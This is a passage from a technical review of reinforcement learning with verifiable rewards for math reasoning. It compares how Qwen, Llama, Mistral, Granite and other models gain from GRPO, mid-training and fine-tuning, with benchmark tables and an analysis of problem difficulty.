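Zeng and colleagues started from base models, which had much more room to improve. They gave each model about 8,000 problems, sampled eight answers to each, and used almost the same settings throughout, though the KL coefficient was ten times higher for the two models above 14B. The difficulty of the problems varied by model. Llama-3.1-8B, Mistral-7B and DeepSeek-Math-7B trained on an easy set of GSM8K and MATH level 1 problems, Qwen2.5-0.5B on MATH levels 1 to 4, and the other six models on levels 3 to 5.

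Llama-3.1-8B nearly doubled its GSM8K score, from 39.7 to 79.2, but rose only from 13.6 to 23.0 on MATH-500 and stayed at 0.2 on AIME 2024. Qwen2.5-0.5B, one sixteenth of Llama's size, started with similar scores and improved from 36.7 to 49.5 on GSM8K and from 15.8 to 34.4 on MATH-500. It therefore finished well ahead of Llama on the harder test and well behind on the easier one, roughly as one would expect given that Llama trained on easier problems. Harder problems might have improved Llama's MATH-500 score, but they might also have caused the model to collapse, as Mistral-7B did when Zeng and colleagues trained it on the hardest set.

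Gains in points also understate how much strong models improve. Qwen2.5-7B gained 13.6 points on MATH-500, from 64.6 to 78.2, not far above Llama's 9.4. But Qwen started with fewer errors, and training removed 38% of them, compared with 11% of Llama's.

By that measure, Mistral-Small-24B improved the most on MATH-500, going from 43.6 to 70.6 and making 48% fewer errors. Its AIME average rose from 0.5 to 13.1, close to the 14.2 of Qwen2.5-14B. Mistral-7B, which is smaller and more than a year older, reached only 15.8 on MATH-500. Large gains are therefore not limited to Qwen, and the developer's name is a poor guide to how a model will respond to training.

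The AIME column is harder to interpret because Zeng and colleagues sampled answers randomly. Random sampling hurts many base models, because one odd token can ruin a whole solution. Before training, Qwen2.5-32B scored 10.0 on AIME 2024 with greedy decoding, which always chooses the likeliest token, but averaged only 4.5 with random sampling. Part of the rise from 4.5 to 27.2 may therefore have come from training making random sampling less harmful. For the other benchmarks, they decoded the base models greedily and sampled from the trained ones, which if anything understates the gains.

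Training settings can matter as much as small differences between model families. When Zeng and colleagues trained Mistral-Small-24B with 32 answers per problem instead of eight, its average accuracy after 100 steps was about 6 points higher.

### Base and instruct starting points

A large gain from RLVR often means only that the starting score was low. Llama-3.1-8B appears in the table twice, once as a base model and once after fine-tuning and preference tuning. Zero RL added 39.5 points on GSM8K and 9.4 on MATH-500, while RLVR at the end of the Tülu 3 recipe added 3.3 and 1.7. But the Tülu 3 model finished with much higher scores, 87.6 on GSM8K and 43.7 on MATH. Supervised fine-tuning alone had already brought it to 31.5 on MATH, above the 23.0 that zero RL reached on MATH-500. The tests and prompts were not identical, but those differences are unlikely to explain a gap this large.

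Some of a base model's gain comes from learning to give answers in a usable form. The clearest sign is in MMLU, a test that has little to do with the training problems. It has four-option multiple-choice questions in 57 subjects, including law, history and medicine, so guessing would score 25. Mistral-Small-24B scored 31.7 before zero RL and 78.8 after it. About 8,000 math problems cannot have taught the model that much law and history, so it must have learned most of the answers before zero RL but failed to present them properly.

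Low baseline scores probably inflate some of the math gains too. DeepSeek-Math-7B rose from 19.4 to 39.6 on MATH-500 after zero RL, but Shao and colleagues had measured 36.2 on MATH for the same base model with a few worked examples in the prompt. Against that baseline, zero RL added about 3 points instead of 20.

For Qwen3-4B-Base, Yin and colleagues tried to separate improvements in formatting from improvements in reasoning by having another language model classify each wrong answer on MATH-500. Before training, 1.8% of the responses had sound reasoning but a badly formatted answer, and 26.6% had faulty reasoning. RLVR reduced these to 0.6% and 19.6%, so most of the 8.2-point gain came from fewer reasoning errors. However, they counted garbled and repetitive output as faulty reasoning, so some of the gain could come from the model learning to finish its answers.

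An instruct model can already follow a prompt and stop when it is done, so a gain from training is more likely to reflect better problem-solving. But it has less room to improve, and its developer may already have trained it on similar problems or used reinforcement learning on it without publishing the details. Yin and colleagues nevertheless used the instruct version of Llama-3.2-3B because the base version did not follow instructions reliably.

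Zeng and colleagues found that supervised fine-tuning before reinforcement learning, which is meant to teach a base model the format, made Mistral-Small-24B's final result worse. When they used a popular general-purpose dataset, the model's average over six benchmarks after reinforcement learning fell from 49.6 without fine-tuning to 48.2 with 10 steps of it, 38.9 with 200 steps, and 33.5 with 2,000 steps. Fine-tuning on a set of short math solutions had a similar effect. The model started with higher scores but finished with lower ones, and it checked its work and listed alternatives less often.

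Fine-tuning before RLVR doesn't always hurt the results. Lambert and colleagues found that a stronger, preference-tuned starting model usually gave better test scores after RLVR than a weaker fine-tuned one. The solutions a model learns to imitate seem to matter more than whether it was fine-tuned. Short solutions train a capable base model to answer briefly, so reinforcement learning has fewer long attempts to reward. Zeng and colleagues stopped after 100 iterations, so a longer run might have closed some of the gap.

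### Llama 3.2 in 2026

Yin and colleagues trained Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct on 5,000 MATH problems for 15 passes. Its score rose from 43.6 to 46.8 on MATH-500 and from 20.6 to 25.4 on Minerva Math, but fell from 15.0 to 14.1 on OlympiadBench, and its AIME average barely changed. The same recipe raised Qwen3-4B-Base from 71.6 to 79.8 on MATH-500 and its AIME average from 7.7 to 14.3. When the team repeated a different Qwen3-4B run with a new random seed, the MATH-500 score changed by 2 points, so Llama's 3.2-point gain is not far above what chance could produce.

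Llama and Qwen3-4B were also trained without any answer checking, on ordinary chat requests instead of math problems. A reward model trained on human preferences scored their responses. Only 4.4% of the requests concerned mathematics or statistics. Llama reached 47.2 on MATH-500 this way and Qwen3-4B reached 79.2, almost exactly what RLVR had achieved. Most of the MATH-500 gain in these two models therefore did not depend on verifiable rewards or on math problems. On the harder AIME problems, Qwen scored higher with RLVR, 14.3 against 11.7.

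Kwiatkowski and colleagues, most of them at Meta, report a far larger gain for the same Llama model, from 17.1 to 42.7 on the MATH test set. They trained it on about 7,000 problems, with 32 answers per problem, using a method closely related to GRPO. Their final score is close to Yin and colleagues' starting score, so the two results differ mainly in the baseline, which can depend heavily on the prompt and the required answer format.

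Their comparison between families is still useful because they treated both models alike. Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct started only 4 points above Llama, at 21.2, and finished 13 points above it, at 55.9. The gap also widened on DeepScaleR, a harder collection of about 39,000 training problems, where Llama went from 10.1 to 28.6 and Qwen from 14.0 to 38.3. These scores are averages of two runs each. Differences in training problems cannot explain this gap, although they might explain the one in the results of Zeng and colleagues.

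### Olmo 3

Olmo 3 7B Think was already a strong reasoning model before its reinforcement learning began. Ettinger and colleagues had fine-tuned it on about 2.3 million examples. The largest group was about 750,000 math responses with long chains of thought, written by QwQ-32B, a reasoning model from Alibaba's Qwen team. They had then preference-tuned it on pairs in which Qwen3-32B wrote the better response and the much smaller Qwen3-0.6B the worse one. The model is therefore not fully independent of the Qwen family.

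The reinforcement learning stage used roughly 100,000 prompts in math, code, instruction following and general chat, and a language model judged the responses that no program could check. MATH rose from 92.4 to 95.1. AIME 2024 fell from 74.6 to 71.6, while AIME 2025 rose from 62.7 to 64.6, so the average of the two exams hardly changed. The model improved more on OMEGA, a newer math benchmark, from 40.5 to 45.0. Its largest gains were in instruction following, with IFEval rising from 75.9 to 88.2. A strong reasoning model can evidently go through a large reinforcement learning stage without improving much on the AIME.

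More training may help. Ettinger and colleagues stopped training the first 32B Think model after 750 steps, then continued the run to 2,300 steps and released the result as Olmo 3.1. It scores 80.6 on AIME 2024 and 78.1 on AIME 2025, and they report that performance was still improving when they ran out of compute.

A separate group of models, Olmo 3 RL-Zero, is better suited to measuring the effect of RLVR itself. Ettinger and colleagues applied RLVR directly to the 7B base model, with one run each for math, code and instruction following, and another on a mixture. They checked the training problems against the pre-training and mid-training data and removed overlaps, which outsiders cannot do for Llama or Qwen.

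### Why Qwen gains more than Llama

One likely reason is how much mathematics a model was trained on before reinforcement learning. Zeng and colleagues trained Llama-3.1-8B and DeepSeek-Math-7B on the same easy problems, and both finished near 79 on GSM8K. On MATH-500, however, DeepSeek-Math gained 20.2 points and Llama 9.4. DeepSeek-Math had undergone extensive mathematical mid-training. Reinforcement learning probably brought out knowledge the model already had, as its few-shot score of 36.2 suggests.

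GRPO can only reinforce correct answers that the model produces. A model that solves a problem 0.2% of the time has a 1.6% chance of producing at least one correct answer in a group of eight, while a model that solves it 4.5% of the time has a 31% chance. A small difference in initial ability can therefore determine whether the model learns anything from a hard problem.

Another explanation is how the models approach a problem. *Cognitive Behaviors that Enable Self-Improving Reasoners* (Gandhi, Chakravarthy and colleagues, 2025) compared the base versions of Qwen2.5-3B and Llama-3.2-3B on Countdown, a game in which the player combines a few given numbers with arithmetic to reach a target. For example, the player can make 32 from 25, 30, 3 and 4 with (30 − 25 + 3) × 4. The game requires very little mathematical knowledge, so it mostly tests the ability to search for a solution.

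Qwen and Llama began with similarly low scores. After 250 steps of identical training with PPO, Qwen solved about 60% of the problems and Llama about 30%. Qwen's improvement began around step 30, when its responses became much longer. Gandhi and colleagues used GPT-4o-mini to look for four habits in the responses: checking intermediate results, backtracking from a failed attempt, setting subgoals, and working backwards from the target. Qwen showed all four more often than Llama before any reinforcement learning. It also showed them more often than Llama-3.1-70B, which is more than twenty times its size.

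To test whether these habits caused the difference, the researchers fine-tuned Llama on Countdown solutions that Claude 3.5 Sonnet had written to display particular habits, then repeated the reinforcement learning. Llama now matched or exceeded Qwen when the examples included backtracking. Reinforcement learning also made the useful habits more common. When the examples displayed all four habits, backtracking and checking increased during training, while setting subgoals and working backwards declined.

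Two controls support this result. To test whether priming helped only by making Llama's responses longer, Gandhi and colleagues primed it with chains of thought that were empty or filled with meaningless placeholders, and Llama stayed at about 30 to 35%. To test whether it helped by showing Llama correct solutions, they used only examples that ended in wrong answers. Llama did just as well as with correct ones, so the habits mattered more than correct answers, at least on this game.

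However, Countdown is unusually well suited to backtracking and checking, because a player solves it by trying combinations, checking them against the target and trying again. A model that does not know the relevant theorem cannot solve an AIME problem by backtracking more often. The experiment also compared only one pair of small models.

The results of Zeng and colleagues on math problems only partly fit the theory. Using GPT-4o to label responses to OlympiadBench, they found that listing cases and checking became three to four times as common in Llama-3.1-8B during zero RL, without any priming, but the model's AIME score did not change. In Mistral-Small-24B, checking and backtracking rose from almost none to about half of the responses, so a model can acquire these behaviors during reinforcement learning even if it rarely shows them at the start. Qwen2.5-7B and 32B showed the behaviors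 from the start, and the frequency changed little during training, but both models' scores still improved considerably.

Other possible explanations for Qwen's advantage are less flattering. Some of its models may have seen the test problems during pre-training, and Qwen2.5-Math improves even when the reward is unrelated to correctness.

Gandhi and colleagues' last experiment suggests that the gap can be narrowed before reinforcement learning begins. They searched OpenWebMath, a public collection of mathematical web pages, for documents that showed the four habits and others that showed almost none. Qwen2.5-32B rewrote both groups as questions with written reasoning and an answer, giving two training sets of 8.3 million tokens each, a tiny amount next to the trillions used in Llama's pre-training. They trained Llama-3.2-3B on one set or the other, then on Countdown as before. It caught up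 with Qwen after training on the set with the habits, but improved only slightly after training on the other. Since the two sets had the same format and size, neither extra mathematical text nor the question-and-answer format can explain the difference.

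## Preparing a model before reinforcement learning

Gandhi and colleagues brought Llama-3.2-3B level with Qwen2.5-3B on a number game by training it on 8.3 million tokens of selected text. Competition math needed tens of thousands of times as much text. In *OctoThinker*, Wang, Zhou and colleagues (2025) first trained the base versions of the same two models with GRPO on about 8,000 MATH problems, sampling 16 answers to each. Qwen improved on both easy and hard tests, and its correct answers grew steadily longer. Llama learned to print an answer box before doing any work and then repeat itself until it reached the limit of 4,096 tokens. Its scores hardly rose, and on GSM8K they fell.

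The choice of problems probably contributed, since they came from levels 3 to 5 of MATH, the set on which Mistral-7B collapsed in experiments by Zeng and colleagues. Llama-3.1-8B, a larger model, had improved when Zeng and colleagues gave it easier problems. Wang and colleagues kept the hard problems and changed the model. They mid-trained Llama-3.2-3B on different mixtures of text and repeated the reinforcement learning for each one.

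### Which text helps Llama

Most of these comparisons used 20 billion tokens of mid-training. The simplest compared two public collections of mathematical web pages, FineMath-4plus and MegaMath-Web-Pro. Before reinforcement learning, the two models had similar scores, with the MegaMath model slightly ahead. Afterwards, the MegaMath model had improved a lot and the FineMath model only marginally. The FineMath model also showed the same failure as before, opening with an empty answer box and then repeating the word "Solution" until it reached the length limit.

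Wang and colleagues attribute this to the quality of the text. To build a larger high-quality collection of their own, MegaMath-Web-Pro-Max, they had Llama-3.1-70B-Instruct grade a sample of millions of web pages from 0 to 5 for their usefulness in studying mathematics. They trained a small classifier on those grades to select similar pages, then had the 70B model rewrite the selected pages, many of which were badly structured. The resulting collection has 73.8 billion tokens. A 3B model trained on it learns partly from text written by a model more than twenty times its size.

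The team next replaced a tenth of the web text with questions and worked solutions, which were either short or long chains of thought that included backtracking and self-checking. Neither kind improved scores much before reinforcement learning. After it, the long solutions led to much higher scores than web text alone, while the short ones made no difference. But the long solutions also made training unstable, with sudden drops in accuracy and sharp rises in response length.

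Adding 1% of ordinary instructions and conversations helped in both cases. With short solutions, the model did better after about 200 steps of reinforcement learning, and its answers lengthened more smoothly. With long solutions, it did better after about 150 steps, but the run still deteriorated later. Wang and colleagues stabilized it with two changes to the reinforcement learning itself. They used a more detailed prompt, which smoothed the growth in answer length, and raised the length limit in stages, from 2,048 tokens for the first 200 steps to 4,096 until step 320 and 8,192 until step 400.

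Mid-training on more text also helped. The team trained one model on 100 billion tokens of MegaMath-Web-Pro-Max and applied reinforcement learning to copies saved after 20, 70 and 100 billion tokens. The 70- and 100-billion copies had about the same scores beforehand, but the 100-billion copy did better after reinforcement learning. This is some of the best evidence in the project that mid-training can prepare a model in ways that its test scores don't show, although it comes from a single mid-training run.

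Finally, Wang and colleagues varied the share of question-and-answer data from 10% to 40%, in 10-billion-token experiments on a model that had already had a long round of mid-training. Larger shares gave better results after reinforcement learning, but the benefit levelled off at 30%. Two datasets built from collections such as GSM8K and MATH worked better than one built from miscellaneous web pages. They describe this as a closer match between the training data and the downstream tasks. Some of the later gain on GSM8K and MATH-500 could therefore come from practice on the same kinds of problem rather than from a general improvement in reasoning.

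### The OctoThinker recipe and its results

The final recipe has two stages. Llama is first trained on 200 billion tokens at a constant learning rate. MegaMath-Web-Pro-Max makes up 72.5% of this text, so training covers that collection about twice. The rest is general web text, code, and questions and answers (5%). The model is then trained on another 20 billion tokens while the learning rate falls, which gives the new material more influence on the model.

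The second stage has three versions, all with 55% mathematical web pages, 10% instructions, 5% general web text and 30% questions and answers. They differ only in the type of solution. "Long" uses long chains of thought, "Short" uses short solutions, and "Hybrid" uses two parts short to one part long. The table gives scores before any reinforcement learning.

| Llama model and test | Original | After 200B tokens | Long | Hybrid | Short |
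|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1B, GSM8K | 7.7 | 30.9 | 37.2 | 42.4 | 44.9 |
| 1B, MATH-500 | 4.6 | 17.4 | 16.4 | 26.4 | 27.8 |
| 3B, GSM8K | 30.5 | 56.0 | 56.1 | 64.4 | 63.3 |
| 3B, MATH-500 | 7.4 | 22.4 | 25.8 | 30.8 | 31.4 |
| 8B, GSM8K | 55.1 | 71.3 | 72.5 | 77.4 | 77.1 |
| 8B, MATH-500 | 20.8 | 34.4 | 37.8 | 42.6 | 38.6 |

Wang and colleagues then applied reinforcement learning to the 1B and 3B models. The 3B Long model finished roughly level with Qwen2.5-3B and well ahead of the original Llama. Hybrid and Short finished slightly behind it, mainly on the harder tests. Before reinforcement learning, the 3B Long model had been the weakest of the three on MATH-500, 5.6 points below Short. At 1B, Long stayed slightly behind even after reinforcement learning.

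The comparison with Qwen is impressive, but it covers only one pair of 3B models, and Wang and colleagues report it as training curves on a few tests. The experiment shows that 220 billion well-chosen tokens were enough to make up the difference, but it can't show what Llama lacked, because Qwen's training data is secret.

### PRISM on seven base models

In March 2026, Runwal, Agrawal and colleagues at IBM Research and the MIT-IBM Watson AI Lab tried a much shorter recipe on a wider range of models in *PRISM*. They trained each of seven base models on about 27 billion tokens, a mixture of general web text, mathematical web pages, code, chat, and worked solutions in math, programming and science. The scores below, again from before reinforcement learning, are averaged over 64 answers per problem.

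| Base model | MATH-500 | AIME 2024 |
|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | 6.5 → 73.5 | 0.1 → 16.5 |
| Mistral-7B | 1.7 → 70.7 | 0.0 → 28.9 |
| Mistral-Small-24B | 26.9 → 80.8 | 0.8 → 32.9 |
| Granite-3.3-8B | 26.1 → 81.1 | 0.5 → 37.2 |
| Granite-4 Micro (3B) | 50.4 → 79.4 | 16.1 → 27.2 |
| Granite-4-H Micro (3B, hybrid) | 30.2 → 82.7 | 7.1 → 33.7 |
| Nemotron-H (8B, hybrid) | 49.5 → 76.6 | 2.1 → 19.2 |

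The two hybrid models, which include Mamba layers, gained about as much as the ordinary models. Llama-3.1-8B reached 73.5 on MATH-500 without any reinforcement learning, compared with 23.0 after the zero RL of Zeng and colleagues. Mistral-7B reached 70.7, compared with 15.8 after the same zero RL.

The low starting scores make the gain look somewhat larger than it is. Llama-3.1-8B starts at 6.5 here, but Zeng and colleagues measured it at 13.6, and Wang and colleagues, who put four worked examples in the prompt, at 20.8. Even from 20.8, the gain would be more than 50 points. Part of the gain comes from the mid-trained model writing out its work. On a sample of MATH-500 problems, Runwal and colleagues found that the median response was 158 tokens for the base model and 1,052 for the mid-trained model.

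They also varied the subjects in the mixture, using Granite-3.3-8B and keeping the total at about 27 billion tokens. With only mathematical reasoning data, the average score on AIME 2024, AIME 2025 and MATH-500 rose from 9.0 to 36.4. It reached 45.0 with code added and 48.8 with both code and science, so material from other subjects seemed to help with mathematics even though it took up some of the tokens.

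That advantage from the science data disappeared after reinforcement learning, so the data was not needed for math scores alone. After reinforcement learning on the same math and code problems, Granite scored 53.2 when mid-training had covered math and code, and 52.0 when it had also included science. Mistral-7B's 12-point difference before reinforcement learning shrank to 0.3 points (48.6 against 48.3), and Llama did slightly better without the science data throughout.

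Including science in mid-training made a large difference on science questions, and the difference remained after reinforcement learning. GPQA-Diamond has graduate-level science questions with four options each, so random guessing scores 25 on average. After reinforcement learning, Granite scored 52.9 if its mid-training had included science and 35.5 if it had not. Changing the subjects in the reinforcement learning problems had a much smaller effect.

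Granite-4 Micro made most of its improvement in the first 10.5 billion tokens, when its math average rose from 26.3 to 40.2. It reached 42.1 after 15.7 billion tokens and 42.4 after 31.5 billion. This does not necessarily contradict the OctoThinker result, where the model kept benefiting up to 100 billion tokens. Runwal and colleagues compared scores before reinforcement learning, and at that stage the last 30 billion tokens in OctoThinker had not improved scores either. The two studies also used different mixtures.

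Mid-training can also weaken some of a model's abilities. All versions of Granite-3.3 lost about 5 points on HellaSwag, a test of everyday common sense. The model also lost most of its ability to use very long texts, because mid-training had used only passages of up to 8,192 tokens. Its score on RULER, a test of finding and using information in long inputs, fell from 59.1 to 6.5 at a length of 128,000 tokens. Averaging its weights with the original model's and then training briefly on long texts raised the score to 42.2.

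### Reinforcement learning on the unprepared models

Runwal and colleagues tested whether the preparation was necessary by applying reinforcement learning directly to four of the base models. On Llama-3.1-8B and Mistral-7B, MATH-500 scores rose modestly, AIME scores stayed near zero, and GPQA-Diamond scores fell below their starting point. Granite-3.3 improved on MATH-500, code and science but made no consistent progress on AIME. Only Nemotron-H made moderate gains on AIME, and Runwal and colleagues suggest that its pre-training may have contained more mathematics.

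The team concludes that mid-training is essential for reinforcement learning, but the comparison was not quite fair to the base models. To select the math problems, the team had the mid-trained Granite model attempt each one 16 times and kept those it solved exactly once. A problem that a mid-trained model solves about 6% of the time may be practically impossible for a base model, and GRPO would then have no correct answers to reinforce.

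The reward was another handicap because it included a bonus for putting the reasoning inside the required tags. Zeng and colleagues had found that strict format rules can ruin the training of a weak base model. An experiment with problems chosen to suit each base model would better test whether mid-training is essential.

It would probably not reverse the AIME result. Llama-3.1-8B's AIME average did not change even when Zeng and colleagues trained the model on easy problems without a format reward. In these studies, no published run enabled an unprepared Llama of this size to solve more than an occasional AIME problem.

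### Dividing the credit between the stages

Runwal and colleagues report scores for three models after each training stage, which shows how much each stage added. Their overall average weights math, code and science equally and covers six benchmarks: the three math tests, two programming tests (LiveCodeBench and Codeforces) and GPQA-Diamond. The table shows results for each model's best pipeline, which included science data in mid-training.

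| Model | Measure | Base | After mid-training | After reinforcement learning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | Six-benchmark average | 7.5 | 21.1 | 29.7 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | Math average | 2.2 | 36.4 | 39.8 |
| Granite-3.3-8B | Six-benchmark average | 11.2 | 29.5 | 41.8 |
| Granite-3.3-8B | Math average | 9.0 | 48.8 | 52.0 |
| Mistral-7B | Six-benchmark average | 9.2 | 25.1 | 35.1 |
| Mistral-7B | Math average | 0.6 | 41.3 | 48.1 |

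On the six-benchmark average, mid-training added roughly 14 to 18 points and reinforcement learning roughly 8 to 12. On math alone, mid-training accounted for a far larger share of the improvement, with Llama gaining 34 points from mid-training and 3.4 from reinforcement learning. Most of reinforcement learning's contribution to the overall average came from GPQA-Diamond, where Llama rose from 21.0 to 36.0 and Granite from 29.1 to 52.9. The mid-trained models had scored close to chance on that benchmark, so some of the rise may have come from learning to answer multiple-choice questions properly. Runwal and colleagues also reported results from each pipeline's best checkpoint, which slightly inflates the last stage's gains.

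These figures describe what each stage added in the order the team applied them. It is not obvious whether mid-training also made reinforcement learning itself more productive for Granite on math. Runwal and colleagues found that reinforcement learning without mid-training left Granite about 37 points lower in math than the full pipeline. The full pipeline with the same problems averaged 51.3, so the model without mid-training would have scored around 14 after reinforcement learning. Reinforcement learning added about 5 points to the model without mid-training and less than 3 to the model with it.

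The points gained are not equivalent. The unprepared model gained on MATH-500, where basic competence and a readable answer can raise the score considerably. The prepared model already scored 81.1 on that benchmark and gained several points on the AIME. Still, PRISM mainly shows that mid-training raises the level from which reinforcement learning starts. The OctoThinker experiments are better evidence that mid-training can also increase the gain, because models that started with nearly equal scores diverged during reinforcement learning.

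Even the test's limit on answer length can change the division. In a separate test on 200 MATH-500 problems, Runwal and colleagues allowed 7,680 tokens per answer instead of 32,000 and asked for step-by-step reasoning.

| Model | Base | After mid-training | After reinforcement learning |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | 2.6 | 43.1 | 64.6 |
| Granite-3.3-8B | 16.9 | 75.5 | 79.5 |
| Nemotron-H 8B | 66.6 | 61.6 | 83.0 |

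In this test, reinforcement learning accounts for 21.5 of Llama's 62 points, compared with only 3.6 of about 70 on MATH-500 in the main test. One plausible reason is that some of the mid-trained model's answers ran past the shorter length limit, and reinforcement learning taught it to finish within the limit. The prompts and problems also differed, so the limit may not explain the whole difference. Nemotron-H got worse after mid-training in this test, although it gained 27 points in the main test. Much of that contrast comes from the base model, which scored 66.6 here and 49.5 in the main test.

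### How much came from stronger models

OctoThinker and PRISM both use solutions written by stronger models. PRISM's mixture and OctoThinker's Long and Hybrid versions include material from Open-R1, a project that collected long chains of thought from DeepSeek-R1. The Long version adds a second set of DeepSeek solutions. Training on these solutions, which developers call distillation, teaches Llama how a far larger model sets out a solution, checks it and recovers from mistakes. Wang and colleagues plan to work on a recipe without distillation in the future.

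The name "mid-training" can obscure how close the method is to supervised fine-tuning. Runwal and colleagues trained on web pages mixed with questions, each joined to its answer by a line break. A project that did the same thing after pre-training and called it fine-tuning would credit a different stage for the results.

Preparing a model does not require a stronger teacher. RRV, Dineen and colleagues (2026), in *Mid-Training with Self-Generated Data Improves Reinforcement Learning in Language Models*, had Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct write its own training solutions to 7,112 GSM8K questions. The prompts asked for approaches from George Pólya's book *How to Solve It*, such as working backwards or splitting the problem into simpler ones. The model made 128 attempts for each question and approach. A verifier removed the incorrect attempts, and a small reward model picked the remaining one that best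 followed the approach. The team then fine-tuned Llama on up to 64 solutions per question before applying GRPO.

Preparation improved results by only a few points. On MATH-500, pass@2 after reinforcement learning was 59.7 with 32 approaches per question and 56.5 without preparation. Averaged over six benchmarks, pass@64 was 48.1 with 16 approaches per question and 44.2 without preparation. The original model had scored 46.3 before any training, so 2.1 points of the 3.9-point advantage came from avoiding a loss that plain reinforcement learning caused.

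With 7,408 training examples in each case, sixteen solutions to each of 463 questions worked about 7% better, in relative terms, than one solution per question. Training on solutions that followed the approaches but ended in wrong answers made the model worse than no preparation. In the number game, by contrast, examples with wrong answers had worked as well as correct ones. The difference may be because the model can try combinations in the game until one fits, while mistakes in grade-school word problems are harder to recover from.

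RRV and colleagues also tried a stronger teacher, QwQ-32B, with 16 solutions to each question. After reinforcement learning, the model that had learned from its own solutions had a higher pass@64, and its pass@1 was as good or better. QwQ's solutions were less varied by the team's measure, and the model trained on them became wordy and repetitive. A stronger teacher therefore doesn't guarantee a better result. However, this experiment used only grade-school questions and far less text than OctoThinker or PRISM, so it can't show that those projects would have done as well without DeepSeek's solutions. The size of their gains suggests they would have done worse.

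Written reasoning also seems to help when it accompanies ordinary text. *Self-Improving Training & Thinking* (2026) compared mid-training Llama-3-8B on raw text with mid-training it on text with added thoughts. The model trained with thoughts did substantially better after the same RLVR on math problems. A model trained with reinforcement learning during mid-training did better still, and kept its lead in reward throughout 1,000 further steps.

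### When fine-tuning lowers the ceiling

Preparation can also lower a model's final performance, as Zeng and colleagues found with Mistral-Small-24B. In one version of the experiment, they fine-tuned the model on about 15,000 short, correct solutions to GSM8K and MATH problems, and started reinforcement learning after 100 and after 500 steps. Both runs started with higher scores than the run from the untouched base model but ended with lower ones, and the run with 500 steps of fine-tuning ended lowest.

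The solutions were good and came from the same sources as the reinforcement learning problems, so poor data is an unlikely explanation. Zeng and colleagues argue that fine-tuning limited the model's exploration. After 500 steps of fine-tuning, listing cases and checking results became much rarer late in reinforcement learning.

OctoThinker's 3B models fit this pattern, since the Short version led on MATH-500 before reinforcement learning and trailed the Long version after it. But RRV and colleagues succeeded with short GSM8K solutions, which suggests that length is only part of the problem. Their model was trained on many different ways to solve each question, while the Mistral model was trained on a much narrower range, which may have left GRPO with few different answers to compare.

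### Studies that control every stage

A few groups have avoided the problem of undisclosed training data by training small models from scratch. In *RL Excursions during Pre-Training*, Bansal, Mohri and colleagues (2026) trained a 1-billion-parameter model on 50 billion tokens, a fifth of them high-quality math. They saved copies of the model during training and applied reinforcement learning, supervised fine-tuning, or fine-tuning followed by reinforcement learning to each one.

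Reinforcement learning on a copy of the model trained on only 4 billion tokens raised its GSM8K score from about 2% to about 18%. Some runs on copies trained on 4 to 10 billion tokens failed to improve, and the reported scores exclude those runs. For copies trained on 10 billion tokens or more, reinforcement learning alone matched fine-tuning combined with reinforcement learning on pass@1.

That result came from fine-tuning on one sample solution per problem. When Bansal and colleagues used all the available solutions, about 23 per problem, fine-tuning followed by reinforcement learning had the best pass@1. So fine-tuning first doesn't always limit how well the model can eventually do, and as in the work of RRV and colleagues, having several solutions to each problem seems to help. Fine-tuning also lowered the average on six tests unrelated to math by 4 to 8 points, while reinforcement learning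 left it almost unchanged.

MATH was too hard for the 1B model to gain much from reinforcement learning alone, so the team tried two remedies. A 4B model trained on the same 50 billion tokens scored higher both before and after reinforcement learning, but its gain was no larger. A 1B model trained on an extra 10 billion tokens rich in math and reasoning gained substantially more. This supports the idea that suitable text increases the gain from reinforcement learning as well as raising the starting score. The extra tokens also made training before reinforcement learning 20% longer, but the content of the text is the likelier cause, since quadrupling the model's size had not increased the gain.

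Zhang, Neubig and Yue (2025), in *On the Interplay of Pre-Training, Mid-Training, and RL on Reasoning Language Models*, used a more controlled setup, with models of only 100 million parameters and artificial word problems. A program generates each problem from a chain of arithmetic operations and writes it as a story about, for example, animals in a zoo or teachers in a school. The number of operations sets the difficulty. An answer counts as correct only if every step is right, which rules out lucky guesses.

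The team pre-trained its models on problems with 2 to 10 operations, then divided a fixed amount of computation between mid-training and reinforcement learning, both on problems with 11 to 14 operations. By the team's accounting, reinforcement learning on one problem, with six answers of 2,048 tokens each, takes as much computation as 5/3 × 6 × 2,048 = 20,480 tokens of mid-training.

The best division of computation between mid-training and reinforcement learning depended on the difficulty of the test problems. On new problems with 11 to 14 operations, using all or most of the computation for mid-training worked best, and 80% mid-training with 20% reinforcement learning had the highest pass@1. On problems with 15 to 20 operations, which were harder than anything in training, 20% mid-training with 80% reinforcement learning worked best. Combining the stages beat reinforcement learning alone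 by 10.8% on these harder problems. Most comparisons of real models don't account for computation, so they can't show whether the computation used in one stage would have improved results more in the other.

Zhang and colleagues also varied the pre-training data. One type of story appeared in problems at every level of difficulty, while a second appeared only in the simplest problems, which had two operations. Half of the reinforcement learning problems then used the second type, with up to 20 operations. Reinforcement learning failed to transfer the model's skills to the second type when that type made up 0.1% or less of the pre-training data, but succeeded at 1%, even on problems with 20 operations.

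A threshold from such a small model and such uniform problems will not transfer directly to Llama, whose training text is far more varied. But the experiment shows how two models with nearly the same pre-training can respond very differently to the same reinforcement learning. The difference came from an amount of simple material small enough that a developer could easily include or omit it without noticing.

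## Choosing the training problems and the mixture of subjects

A training problem is useful only if the model sometimes solves it and sometimes fails, since the model learns nothing under GRPO from a group of answers that are all correct or all wrong. The right difficulty therefore depends on the model, and Llama may learn very little from problems that suit Qwen. Developers also have to decide how many problems they need and whether to add other subjects, such as code or logic puzzles.

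### How often a group gives a signal

Suppose a model solves a problem with probability p on each attempt and writes G independent answers. The chance that all of them are correct is p^G, and the chance that all are wrong is (1 − p)^G. In every other case the group gives a signal, which therefore has a probability of

1 − p^G − (1 − p)^G

For a group of G = 8 answers to a problem the model solves with probability p = 0.5, the chance that the group contains both correct and incorrect answers is 1 − 0.004 − 0.004, or about 99%. For p = 0.01 it is 1 − 0.923, or about 8%, since p^G is negligible. About 12 out of 13 groups on such a problem are therefore wasted because they contain no correct answer.

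| Chance of solving the problem | 8 answers | 16 answers | 32 answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 8% | 15% | 28% |
| 10% | 57% | 81% | 97% |
| 50% | 99% | over 99.9% | over 99.9% |
| 90% | 57% | 81% | 97% |
| 99% | 8% | 15% | 28% |

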